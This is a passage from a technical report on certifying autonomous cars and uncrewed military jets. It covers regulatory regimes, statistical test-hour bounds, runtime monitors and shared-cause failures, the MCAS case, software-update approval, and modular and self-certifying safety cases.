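roboticlab.eu objects that nearly all standards and regulations in this field govern the process. A developer who doesn't know how to validate a learned component gets little help from them, and a regulator cannot tell whether the developer's list of scenarios is complete. The objection is largely right about the four standards. The notes go too far when they count a US rule on automatic emergency braking as the only regulation on the market that isn't about process, since Regulation 157 also sets measurable limits.

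### The regimes compared

| | US military aircraft | UN and EU type approval | UK Act of 2024 | US cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | The service's own airworthiness authority | A national approval authority | The transport secretary | None federally; some states issue permits |
| Timing | Before flight, in stages | Before sale | Before use as self-driving | Manufacturer certifies before sale; NHTSA checks afterwards |
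| Numerical target | MIL-STD-882E's example scale goes down to one in a million over an item's life | EU: indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour; UN: none | None; careful and competent driver | None for automated driving |
| Learned components | No separate route; an official may accept the remaining risk | Part of the manufacturer's safety evidence | Part of the evidence for authorisation | No specific federal rule |
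| The human | Trained by the service and under orders | Monitored driver under Regulation 157; EU remote operator who may not drive | User-in-charge with limited immunity, or a licensed operator | States license drivers and set rules for driverless use |
| After approval | The service investigates accidents and can ground the fleet | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer | Continuing duty on the named company | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |

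The military's number covers a whole service life, so it is easy to misread. For a jet that flies 5,000 hours, one in a million over its life equals one in 5 billion per flight hour. A programme can also choose a different scale.

### Using a safety case in the other sector

A company that makes both aircraft and road vehicles could reuse evidence about a part whose behaviour doesn't depend on its surroundings. For example, tests showing that an operating system prevents one program from overwriting another's memory on a particular chip are relevant to both a jet and a car that use the same chip and settings. Engineers can also reuse the proof of a Simplex switch if they replace the model of the vehicle's motion and recalculate the recoverable set. The authority in the new sector would still want the evidence presented according to its own standard, because DO-178C and ISO 26262 require different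 records.

A part's safety grade transfers to a new vehicle less readily than its test results. Suppose a fault in a car's steering sensor could kill someone in a common driving situation, but at least 99 per cent of drivers could correct it. Under ISO 26262, the requirement to prevent that fault is rated ASIL B. With nobody at the controls to correct the fault, the rating rises to ASIL D. An engineer who put the sensor in an uncrewed jet because it was "approved to ASIL B" would be relying on a rating based on a driver being able to correct the fault. A car company could make the same mistake when building a driverless taxi from the parts of a Level 2 car.

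Evidence about perception hardly transfers between cars and jets. Millions of kilometres on motorways show how well a car recognises lorries and lane markings, but not how well a jet's sensors identify aircraft. Evidence from a jet's test flights also transfers poorly to cars, because engineers may have kept the risk low by flying over an empty range with a trained operator watching, and a city street offers neither protection.

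A company also cannot carry over a military acceptance of risk to a car. When a military official accepts a high risk, the decision covers a particular aircraft, with stated limits and a purpose that the service considers worth the risk. In a car's safety case, the official's signature would show only that the engineers had found a danger and not removed it.

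## Showing that dangerous failures are rare enough

The safer a vehicle is, the longer it takes to prove how safe it is. The European rules on driverless taxis give an indicative figure of one death in 10 million hours of operation. A team with 20 test cars could drive for several years without a death even if the true rate was ten times higher, at one in a million hours.

### How many hours a test needs

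Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a steady rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Engineers can reject any rate for which that chance is below 5 per cent, so the highest rate they cannot reject is given by

e^(−λT) = 0.05, or λ = 2.996/T ≈ 3/T

After T hours without a failure, they can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/T. The table applies this to two illustrative fleets.

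| | Cars | Military aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 failure in 10 million hours | 1 failure in 1 million hours |
| Failure-free hours needed | 30 million | 3 million |
| Fleet | 1,000 cars, 10 hours a day | 500 aircraft, 200 hours a year |
| Hours per year | 3.65 million | 100,000 |
| Time needed | About 8 years | 30 years |

If one failure occurs during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/T, and the cars need 13 years instead of eight. A design that meets the target can also fail the test through bad luck. If the cars' true failure rate were half the target, they would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30 million hours without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, they would need a rate about 28 times lower than the target.

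Short test programmes support only weak claims. The new autopilot on the YFQ-42A had made about 43 flights when a fault in it destroyed the aircraft. Even if all 43 had gone perfectly, they would have shown with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of failure was below about 7 per cent per flight.

The 3/T bound does not include what engineers know from proofs and from tests of individual parts, so a safety case can reasonably support a stronger claim than the driving hours alone would. That claim then depends on the additional knowledge being right. The bound also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test, and a software update can break that assumption.

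### What a monitor saves, and what shared causes cost

A runtime monitor is meant to replace one impossible test with two manageable ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car's driving channel makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and its checker misses one error in 1,000. If the misses are independent of the errors, the combined rate is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1 million hours

A developer can test the driving channel's figure in 3,000 failure-free hours. The checker's figure takes longer to test, because the driving channel has to make 3,000 errors and the checker has to catch every one. At one error per 1,000 hours, that would take 3 million hours, the same as testing the whole car against the combined target. The checker therefore reduces testing only if engineers can prove part of its behaviour or create errors on purpose, for example by deleting a vehicle from the driving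 channel's list of objects and checking that the car still brakes.

Artificial errors leave out whatever would have caused the real ones. A low sun might hide a lorry from the driving channel's camera and from the checker's camera as well. If a share s of the driving channel's errors also blinds the checker, the checker misses all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest:

rate = 1/1,000 × (s + (1 − s) × 1/1,000)

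| Errors that also blind the checker | Combined failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 hours | 2 times higher |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 hours | 11 times higher |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 hours | 51 times higher |

At 5 per cent, making the checker better at catching errors outside the shared group hardly lowers the rate. Even if it caught all of them, the rate would still be 50 times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

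Engineers try to reduce shared failures by building the two channels differently. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) cite experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main shared-failure concern is a software fault present in every identical copy and the established defence is diverse design. They also warn against using a learned model's own confidence as the check, because it shares the model's blind spots. Their company builds systems with separate checks, so they have an interest in the argument, but the point about blind spots follows from the fact that the model produces its own confidence score.

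Different designs can fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification, then ran a million tests on each version. Several versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because the programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. A driving channel and a checker may both have trouble with a pedestrian in an unusual costume, especially if both were trained on the same labelled pictures. Nobody has published a measured value of s for a driverless car that an authority could apply to other designs.

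### Why code coverage says little about a learned component

Coverage, the share of a program that tests have exercised, can be complete for a learned component after very few tests. Consider a toy component that brakes when

0.8 × radar + 0.3 × camera > 0.5

Each input is 1 if the sensor detects an obstacle and 0 if not. Suppose that further training changes both weights to 0.6.

| Radar | Camera | Weights 0.8 and 0.3 | Weights 0.6 and 0.6 |
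|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Brakes | Brakes |
| 0 | 0 | Does not brake | Does not brake |
| 0 | 1 | Does not brake | Brakes |

The first two tests run the only line of code and produce both outcomes, so they fully cover either version. Both versions give the same results on these tests, even though one version brakes whenever the camera alone raises a false alarm. A tester could try all four combinations here, but not every picture a real camera might produce.

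Researchers have proposed measuring test coverage of a neural network by counting the neurons activated instead of the lines of code executed. Zheng and colleagues report that participants in a research seminar considered neural coverage, accuracy and varied inputs to be limited evidence of a whole system's safety. For example, two networks can each recognise 99.9 per cent of pedestrians in a test set, even if one misses the same pedestrian in every frame until the car reaches her and the other misses different pedestrians for one frame each, causing no harm.

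The car industry's guidance on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, as quoted in slides by the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs. The guidance instead offers principles for a safety argument that each project must build for itself.

### The unfinished aviation rules

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that develops aviation standards, are trying to write a more definite process for aviation. They formed a joint committee in 2019 and plan to publish a standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment (SAE's ARP6983 and EUROCAE's ED-324). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026.

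They missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December. Supporting information is due in June 2027, along with a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and reward. DARPA's research teams used reinforcement learning to create dogfighting agents for the X-62A. The standard may therefore be least ready for components like the uncrewed jet's mission autonomy.

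The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aircraft, is also partway through its work. In a paper for a regional conference, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that the training data represent the conditions of use, that a learned component works on new inputs, and that somebody will notice if its performance declines.

EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and invited comments for three months. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, describes it as a generic framework that a second proposal will apply to particular parts of aviation. The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works under their oversight, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 EASA had published neither its responses to the comments nor the second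 proposal.

In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation" in which the human user may be remote or absent. Developers can use it to prepare, but it isn't binding.

The EU's AI Act will not settle this sooner. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Act's duties for AI used as a safety component in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, and that the Act relies mainly on each sector's own laws for aircraft and motor vehicles. The Act doesn't apply to purely military systems, and EASA doesn't certify military aircraft. An air force could voluntarily adopt either body's methods, as many already do with DO-178C, but in late 2026 those methods are still drafts.

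### What driverless cars have shown on the road

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their rates of ordinary crashes with those of human drivers. The most recent comparison that has clearly passed peer review appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles (91 million km) that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. The human crash rates are calculated from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates.

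Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. All the researchers work for Waymo, but the company must report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the crash count.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a newer study done outside Waymo by IIHS, a US road-safety institute that insurers fund. The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22 per cent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

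| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | About 50 million miles | About 222 billion miles |
| Police-reportable crashes | 64 | 900,509 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.3 | 4.1 |

The difference is 68 per cent. With only 64 crashes, the margin of error due to chance runs from roughly 60 to 76 per cent, so luck cannot plausibly explain the result. The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo's rate was 35 per cent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. Human drivers at the average rate would have had two or three crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result substantially.

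Crash reports and police records don't allow a full comparison between autonomous vehicles and human drivers, because people don't report about half of all crashes. Insurance claims avoid part of this problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with newer human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

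Injury figures are harder to interpret because many driverless taxis are empty when they crash. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort the federal crash reports of all US operators. In the more serious driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 14 per cent of cases when the taxi was empty and 44 per cent when it carried a passenger, compared with 66 per cent for human-driven vehicles. Empty taxis account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Having fewer people in cars does reduce injuries, but this part of the benefit does not come from driving skill.

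Jang also found signs of better driving. In serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Sudden braking by automated cars could also lower this ratio by causing other vehicles to hit them, but Jang found no sign of such braking in how the cars were moving at impact. The study is a single-author preprint and compares types of crash, not how often crashes happen.

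The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers do on city streets in the places studied. The results do not cover freeways, which IIHS left out because Waymo did not carry passengers on them during the study. They also cannot support claims about another company's cars or justify approving a new design before it has driven on public roads.

Deaths are too rare for existing driving records to give the same confidence. To show that its death rate is no higher than the European figure of one per 300 million km, a fleet would need to drive 900 million km (560 million miles) without a death. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, so even with no deaths it would have driven little more than a third of the distance needed.

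### Why combat aircraft cannot copy this

Some evidence about the uncrewed jet can build up in the same way, as every take-off, landing and peacetime patrol adds to the record of its flight software. This record grows slowly, and an air force may fly uncrewed jets less than crewed ones because they have no pilots aboard who need practice.

The jet's mission autonomy has a different problem, since peacetime flying rarely includes the conditions that matter most. Crews cannot fire live missiles at occupied aircraft to count mistaken attacks. They can use targets, simulated weapons and other pilots playing the enemy, but those pilots know the exercise's safety rules and may not know the real enemy's tactics. An enemy will also keep its best jamming and decoys secret until a war.

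A hostile opponent also breaks the assumption behind the 3/T bound. Pedestrians don't look for ways to fool a car's camera, but an enemy who finds a decoy that fools one jet will use it against every jet, so a failure that occurred once in 10,000 exercise hours could occur on every mission. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report from a series of research workshops, makes the general point that an assurance argument holds only for the conditions and threats assumed in it, and that an autonomous system's surroundings may include adversaries.

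Air forces also lack a good human benchmark. Road researchers had 900,000 police-reported crashes for comparison, whereas air forces have a small number of known mistaken attacks from different wars, under different rules and with different equipment. A wartime record would eventually provide better data, but commanders have to decide whether to use the jet before that record exists.

### How far simulation can fill the gap

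Simulation can produce dangerous situations much faster than roads or test ranges. A thousand computers, each running ten times faster than real time, could complete 30 million hours of driving in about four months. These hours count towards the bound only if the simulated vehicle fails whenever the real one would.

There is good evidence that simulation can accurately reproduce the movement of the vehicle itself. Regulators qualify the most advanced airline training simulators by checking that they match recorded flight data within set tolerances. Simulators become less accurate outside the conditions those data cover. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration added requirements for simulators that teach recovery from a full stall, because many existing models represented the aircraft poorly once it had stalled.

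Jäger's team found simulation a fairly good guide to setting up the monitor on its slow wheeled robot. After AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, DARPA reported some differences from the simulated results but no major problems. Both cases show that a learned controller can move from simulation to reality, but neither involved enough hours to check a prediction about rare failures.

Perception and the behaviour of other people are harder to simulate. A neural network that processes camera images may respond differently to a computer-generated pedestrian than to a real one in the rain, even if both look real to a person. Developers can replay recorded sensor data instead, but then the other road users cannot react. If the simulated car brakes a second earlier than the real one did, the recorded lorry behind keeps to its original path and drives through it. Developers have to replace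 the recording with a model of the lorry driver, and then show that the model reacts as real drivers do.

Running a simulator for longer cannot reveal failures whose causes it leaves out. Suppose a simulator reproduces the causes of 90 per cent of a car's dangerous failures. If engineers use it to find and remove all of those causes, the real failure rate falls to a tenth of its original level, and more simulated hours will not reduce it further.

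Choosing test cases carefully saves time but introduces another assumption. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* describes a way to convert results from 118 selected 15-second cases, about half an hour of driving in total, into an estimated accident rate. If the cases were an ordinary random sample, passing all 118 would show only that the car failed in fewer than about 2.5 per cent of such cases. The accident rate estimate is a much stronger claim. It depends on the weight the method gives each case, and so on whether the cases represent the rare dangers of real roads.

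The European rules on driverless taxis let manufacturers use simulation if they show that the tools are credible, including by comparison with physical tests. An authority can check 50 simulated braking tests by repeating them on a track in a few days and comparing the stopping distances, but checking a simulated rate of one death in 10 million hours would take the same 30 million hours of real driving that the simulation was supposed to replace. For the uncrewed jet, even the smaller comparison is only partly possible, because engineers must guess what the enemy's decoys will look like before they can simulate them.

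## Approving many authority levels, and approving changes to them

The test hours calculated so far are for a vehicle that works the same way throughout. A vehicle with several authority levels behaves differently at each one, and its behaviour also depends on which of its sensors, links and people are available.

### Counting the configurations

Suppose the uncrewed jet has the four authority levels of the earlier worked example. Its link can be good, weak or lost, its sensors good or degraded, and its operator available or busy. That gives

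4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations

Two such jets flying together have 48 × 48 = 2,304, because each can be in any configuration whatever the other is doing.

Changes between configurations also need evidence. From any configuration, one jet can change in seven ways: to three other authority levels, two other link states, one other sensor state or one other operator state. One jet therefore has 48 × 7 = 336 possible single changes, and a pair has 2,304 × 14 = 32,256. At ten minutes each, a test team could try every change once in 56 hours for one jet, but would need 5,376 hours for a pair. The team would still learn almost nothing about rare failures from one trial of each change.

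A designer can shorten the list by forbidding some combinations. Level 3, at which the jet chooses its own search pattern, might require good sensors. Level 1, at which it follows headings from the operator, might require a good link and an available operator. These two rules leave 32 of the 48 combinations. The test team still can't ignore the other 16, because if the link fails at Level 1, the jet is in a forbidden combination until the software reacts.

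A lower level is also not always safer. Level 1 depends on the link more than Level 2 does, because at Level 2 the jet flies a route that a person has already approved. If the jet loses its link and then has to give up Level 2, it must go straight to Level 0, since at Level 1 it would wait for headings that cannot arrive. A certifier has to find every case where the next level down is unsafe, whereas a vehicle with one level and one fallback has only one transition to examine.

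### What model checking and testing can show

The number of configurations, 2,304, is small for a model checker. But Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that no finite model can accurately capture the physical world, so engineers have to simplify it, and the simplification is likely to be wrong somewhere.

| Question | Model checking | Testing |
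|---|---|---|
| Can two holders ever command one function? | Covers every sequence in the model | Covers only the sequences tried |
| Does the level fall in time when the link fails? | Yes, if the model includes timing | Yes, on the real hardware, for the cases tried |
| Does the jet stay steady if its level changes in a hard turn? | Only with a simplified model of flight | Yes, at the speeds and in the winds flown |
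| Are the sensors right when the software rates them "good"? | No, the model takes the rating as given | Only where testers know the right answer |

Both methods miss any state that nobody listed. For example, a link might carry the jet's reports to the operator but not the operator's commands to the jet. Adding that state raises the count from 48 to 64 for one jet, and from 2,304 to 4,096 for two. Fisher and colleagues observe that certification usually assumes a finite, unchanging set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand, and that this assumption may not hold for a complex autonomous system.

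For teams of vehicles, *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each change to a shared plan instead of checking every combination in advance. Any program, including a language model, may propose a change, but the change takes effect only if it passes fixed checks, such as whether another robot has already reserved the same workstation. The paper reports fewer invalid assignments in a 12-robot factory scenario and in construction benchmarks. It makes no claim of physical safety, since its proof covers only the rules in the shared record and assumes that the record never shows conditions as better than they are.

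### Approved parts that are unsafe together

Approving each part separately would avoid most of the multiplication, but only if each part's assumptions still hold once engineers combine the parts. In the earlier example of a car approaching a queue at 20 m/s, the monitor had to act at about 54 metres, assuming the brakes needed 0.25 seconds to take effect. If the brake supplier gained approval for brakes that need 0.4 seconds, both parts would meet their specifications, but the car would need about 59 metres and, in the worst case, would hit the queue at 24 km/h.

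Assumptions can also be circular. The developer of the jet's mission autonomy might assume that the flight software rejects any route that leaves too little fuel, while the developer of the flight software assumes that the mission autonomy never requests one. Both systems can pass separate reviews even though neither checks the fuel.

Two protective functions can require opposite actions. In July 2002, two airliners were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems had correctly instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of these instructions, was giving the opposite instruction to the crew that should have climbed. They obeyed him and descended, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. International rules were not clear enough about which instruction should prevail. NASA's EVAA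 ranks the monitors within one aircraft, but two aircraft from different designers need a ranking that both follow.

Approving the system and the person separately can also leave the handover between them untested. Type approval covers the motorway car's driving system, and a driving licence shows that its owner can drive, but neither shows how well the owner drives in the first three seconds after looking up from a film.

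### How MCAS gained authority

Evidence about authority can go out of date before a vehicle enters service. MCAS is software that lowers the 737 MAX's nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for a rare manoeuvre at high speed, then extended it to low speeds in 2016 after test flights.

| | Original design | After the extension, at low speed |
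|---|---|---|
| Movement per activation | Up to 0.6 degrees | Up to 2.5 degrees |
| Conditions for acting | High angle to the airflow and high g-force | High angle to the airflow |
| Activations needed to use up the nose-down travel (just under 5 degrees) | 8 or 9 | 2 |

MCAS therefore gained authority while its gate became looser. The limit also applied to each activation, not to the total, so MCAS could move the stabiliser as far as its stops by activating repeatedly.

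The safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA still listed 0.6 degrees. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and pilot-training staff later told government auditors that they had not known. The FAA said the change had not triggered a new assessment because officials considered high-speed flight more critical.

Boeing also had not tested its assumption about pilots under realistic conditions. The NTSB found that the company's simulator trials reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the false sensor reading that caused it, which would also have set off stall and airspeed warnings. An international review panel said that the documents sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function.

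The KC-46, a military tanker based on the Boeing 767, has its own MCAS. The US Air Force said in 2019 that the tanker's version compares two sensors and that pilots can override it by moving the control column. The original 737 MAX version had the same name and purpose but neither of these safeguards, so the tanker's safety record was poor evidence that the airliner's version was safe.

### Updating a car after approval

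Two UN regulations deal with software changes to cars. Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates and the manufacturer's system for managing them. The certificate for that system lasts at most three years before it needs an extension, according to slides by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021).

The manufacturer must also assess every update, whether it is installed over the air or by cable in a workshop. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer uses this assessment to determine whether the update affects the existing type approval or requires an extension. An identification number, the RXSWIN, links each approval to the software it covers, and the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which versions that number represents.

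Much depends on the manufacturer's judgment of which changes matter. Raising the top speed of automated driving from 60 to 130 km/h clearly needs an extension. Raising the confidence threshold for classifying a shape as a pedestrian from 0.5 to 0.6 might cause the car to overlook more pedestrians without changing any figure in the approval documents. Boeing and the FAA faced the same kind of question about MCAS. An audit of the update process can confirm that somebody assessed the change, but it does not ensure that the assessment was correct.

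GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to let manufacturers seek separate software approvals for registered cars and new ones under 13 regulations, including Regulation 157. This would help when newer cars have different hardware, because the same update may behave differently on older and newer sensors. By May 2026, a UNECE subgroup was also working on approval of individual components, but UNECE had not settled how identification numbers should apply to them.

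UNECE records that several national delegations have opposed automatic mutual recognition of certificates for manufacturers' management systems. Their caution is reasonable because a weak update process in one country could affect every later version of a car sold in the others.

### The US defence software instruction

American military policy is moving towards faster software updates. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September. It requires development teams to treat testing, compliance checks and deployment as "continuous activities, not final gates".

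Under the instruction, approved software factories must produce machine-readable evidence, such as lists of components, security scans and records of how they built each program. Officials in other parts of the military must accept this evidence instead of repeating the assessment. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. For software that uses AI, teams must set performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring performance against them in operation.

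This evidence supports an approval that mainly concerns whether software is secure enough to run on military systems. The instruction lists software safety among its minimum requirements, but its procedures include no step for renewing an airworthiness approval. New mission autonomy software could pass a security scan with no findings and still fly the aircraft too close to the crewed fighter. Airworthiness rules still apply, so the Air Force has to fit two approvals that require different evidence into one fast schedule.

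The Army has gone in the same direction. MeriTalk's *Army Overhauls Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery* reports a July memo that directs test organisations to accept suppliers' test data when feasible and to test during development. This saves time and can reveal faults earlier, but a supplier's tests may be based on the supplier's own mistaken assumptions. The Department of War's instruction keeps periodic independent government testing for cybersecurity.

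### Changing the supplier of the mission autonomy

The flights in which one jet switched between two companies' programs showed that the common interface works, but not how much evidence each new program needs. That depends on what the original approval assumed. Most of the original evidence still applies if engineers showed that the flight software stays safe under any permitted sequence of commands, but not if they tested only the sequences that the first supplier's program produced.

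| Evidence for the original approval | Can the Air Force reuse it for a new supplier? |
|---|---|
| Flight software rejects damaged, late or forbidden commands | Yes, if the interface and flight software are unchanged |
| Programs cannot interfere through shared hardware | Only after new tests, because the new program uses the hardware differently |
| The airframe lasts as long as planned | Only if the new program manoeuvres no harder or more often |
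| The jet keeps clear of the crewed fighter | Only the proof of an independent monitor, if there is one |
| Operators understand what the jet will do | No |
| Weapons approval | Only if the change is too small to require a new review |

The airframe row is easy to overlook because a program can wear out an airframe early even if every turn stays within the approved limits. If an airframe can withstand 100,000 hard turns, a program that makes 20 an hour would wear it out in 5,000 hours, and one that makes 200 an hour would do so in 500.

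The number of combinations also grows. Six suppliers and two types of jet make 12 pairings, and if each supplier issues an update every month, the Air Force must consider 144 new pairings a year, each starting with no flight hours of its own. A practical policy would set in advance which changes need only automatic tests, which need test flights and which need a new airworthiness finding. Someone other than the supplier should decide which group a change belongs to.

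### Proving who is asking

Every gate that requires a person's permission also requires proof that the permission is genuine. A jet receives this permission as a message, which it usually checks with a code calculated from the message and a secret key. A correct code shows that the sender had the key and that nobody altered the message on the way. A serial number or time stamp, like those on the mission autonomy's messages, lets the jet reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

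Someone who takes over an operator's console can send orders that pass these checks, because the orders carry valid codes. The software must therefore also check whether that operator may command that function at that moment, and the console must verify who is using it. The weapons test described earlier confirms only that the system received a valid message of consent, not that an authorised person consented to this target.

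Stricter proof can lock out the rightful operator. If a key expires during a flight, the jet will reject the operator's orders, which has the same effect as a lost link. Designers might accept weaker proof for an order to stop than for an order to attack. But stop orders still need protection, because anyone able to forge one could halt a fleet of taxis across a city.

Software updates need the strongest proof, because anyone who can install a new program can rewrite the gates. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates, and the Department of War's instruction calls for a cryptographically verifiable chain of custody. But a valid signature only shows where an update came from, so Boeing could have correctly signed the version of MCAS with expanded authority even though it was unsafe.

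### Modular safety cases

In a modular safety case, each part of the system has its own safety argument and a written contract stating what it assumes and what it guarantees. Another argument shows that the contracts are compatible. In the braking example, the monitor's contract would assume a delay of at most 0.25 seconds, but the brake's would guarantee only a delay of at most 0.4 seconds, so an engineer could find the conflict without driving the car. After an update, engineers would re-examine only the changed part and the contracts it affects.

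This remedy has the most practical evidence behind it. DO-297, civil aviation guidance available since 2005, covers computers that run several aircraft programs. Developers can gain acceptance for the computer and each program in steps, but must still provide evidence about the complete aircraft. Airliners with such computers are in service, but their programs are conventional software whose behaviour engineers can specify. Nobody knows how to write an equally precise guarantee for a learned component that recognises pedestrians.

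Contracts also cover only the assumptions somebody wrote down. A contract limiting MCAS to 0.6 degrees would have exposed the change to 2.5 degrees, but it would have exposed the untested belief that pilots would respond correctly amid several warnings only if an engineer had listed that as an assumption too.

### Approval by site and task

*ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance; Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes approving robots in three layers: tests of the AI model, an independent assessment of the whole system, and permission for one robot to do one class of task at one site. This permission is provisional at first and becomes "earned" after supervised work. If performance falls, the robot automatically loses one level of autonomy. A robot that keeps learning on site has a lower maximum level of autonomy than one whose software changes only through tested updates.

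For conditional autonomy in a care home, the proposal requires at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, and correct use of the fallback steps at least 98 per cent of the time. Over 400 hours, the limit allows one intervention. A robot that needed one could still have a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours at 95 per cent confidence, nearly five times the limit. A robot with a true rate of one intervention per 100 hours would have a 9 per cent chance of meeting the limit over those 400 hours.

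Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated these thresholds. *ARC* is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from the company that devised two of the three layers. Its worked example is a hypothetical meal-delivery robot, and it reports no trials on a vehicle.

Tying permission to a place is sensible, and the European rules for driverless taxis already do this through predefined areas. Tying it to one robot works poorly for fleets. With 1,000 taxis, 20 districts and three tasks, a company would need 60,000 permissions and 24 million supervised hours. If identical taxis could share evidence, it would need 60 permissions and 24,000 hours. Automatically lowering an aircraft's authority level also needs care, because the next level down may depend on a communications link that has just failed.

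### Systems that check their own certification

In their 2018 proposal, Fisher and colleagues use "self-certification" to mean that a system checks whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator certified it. Despite the name, they do not expect the system to certify itself again after it leaves those limits. The system carries a "safety model" drawn from its safety case and a "self model" of its own parts, and a central program uses both to decide whether to continue.

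In one example, a drone must report its status at least once a second. When its antenna is damaged, a monitor detects that the drone can no longer meet this requirement. The central program then checks whether the drone can still send even if it cannot receive, or has another way to communicate. If it can do neither, the drone may have to land.

The example also shows how hard such models are to write. Fisher and colleagues define a working antenna as one that can both send and receive. A damaged antenna might still be able to send, but their monitor infers that it cannot. This mistake would only cause a false alarm, but the opposite mistake could leave a real violation undetected. Fisher and colleagues plan to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from long, informal safety cases would be extremely complex.

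Of the three remedies, the proposal has the least supporting evidence. It describes an architecture and one worked example, but reports no flight trial or measured error rate. Runtime monitors such as Auto GCAS show that software can enforce particular limits, but not that it can recognise every departure from a whole safety case.

A monitor's usefulness also depends on people updating the safety model independently of the design. A monitor on the 737 MAX with the original limit of 0.6 degrees would have raised an alarm at the first 2.5-degree movement on a test flight, but not if the engineers who enlarged MCAS had simply changed the monitor's limit as well.
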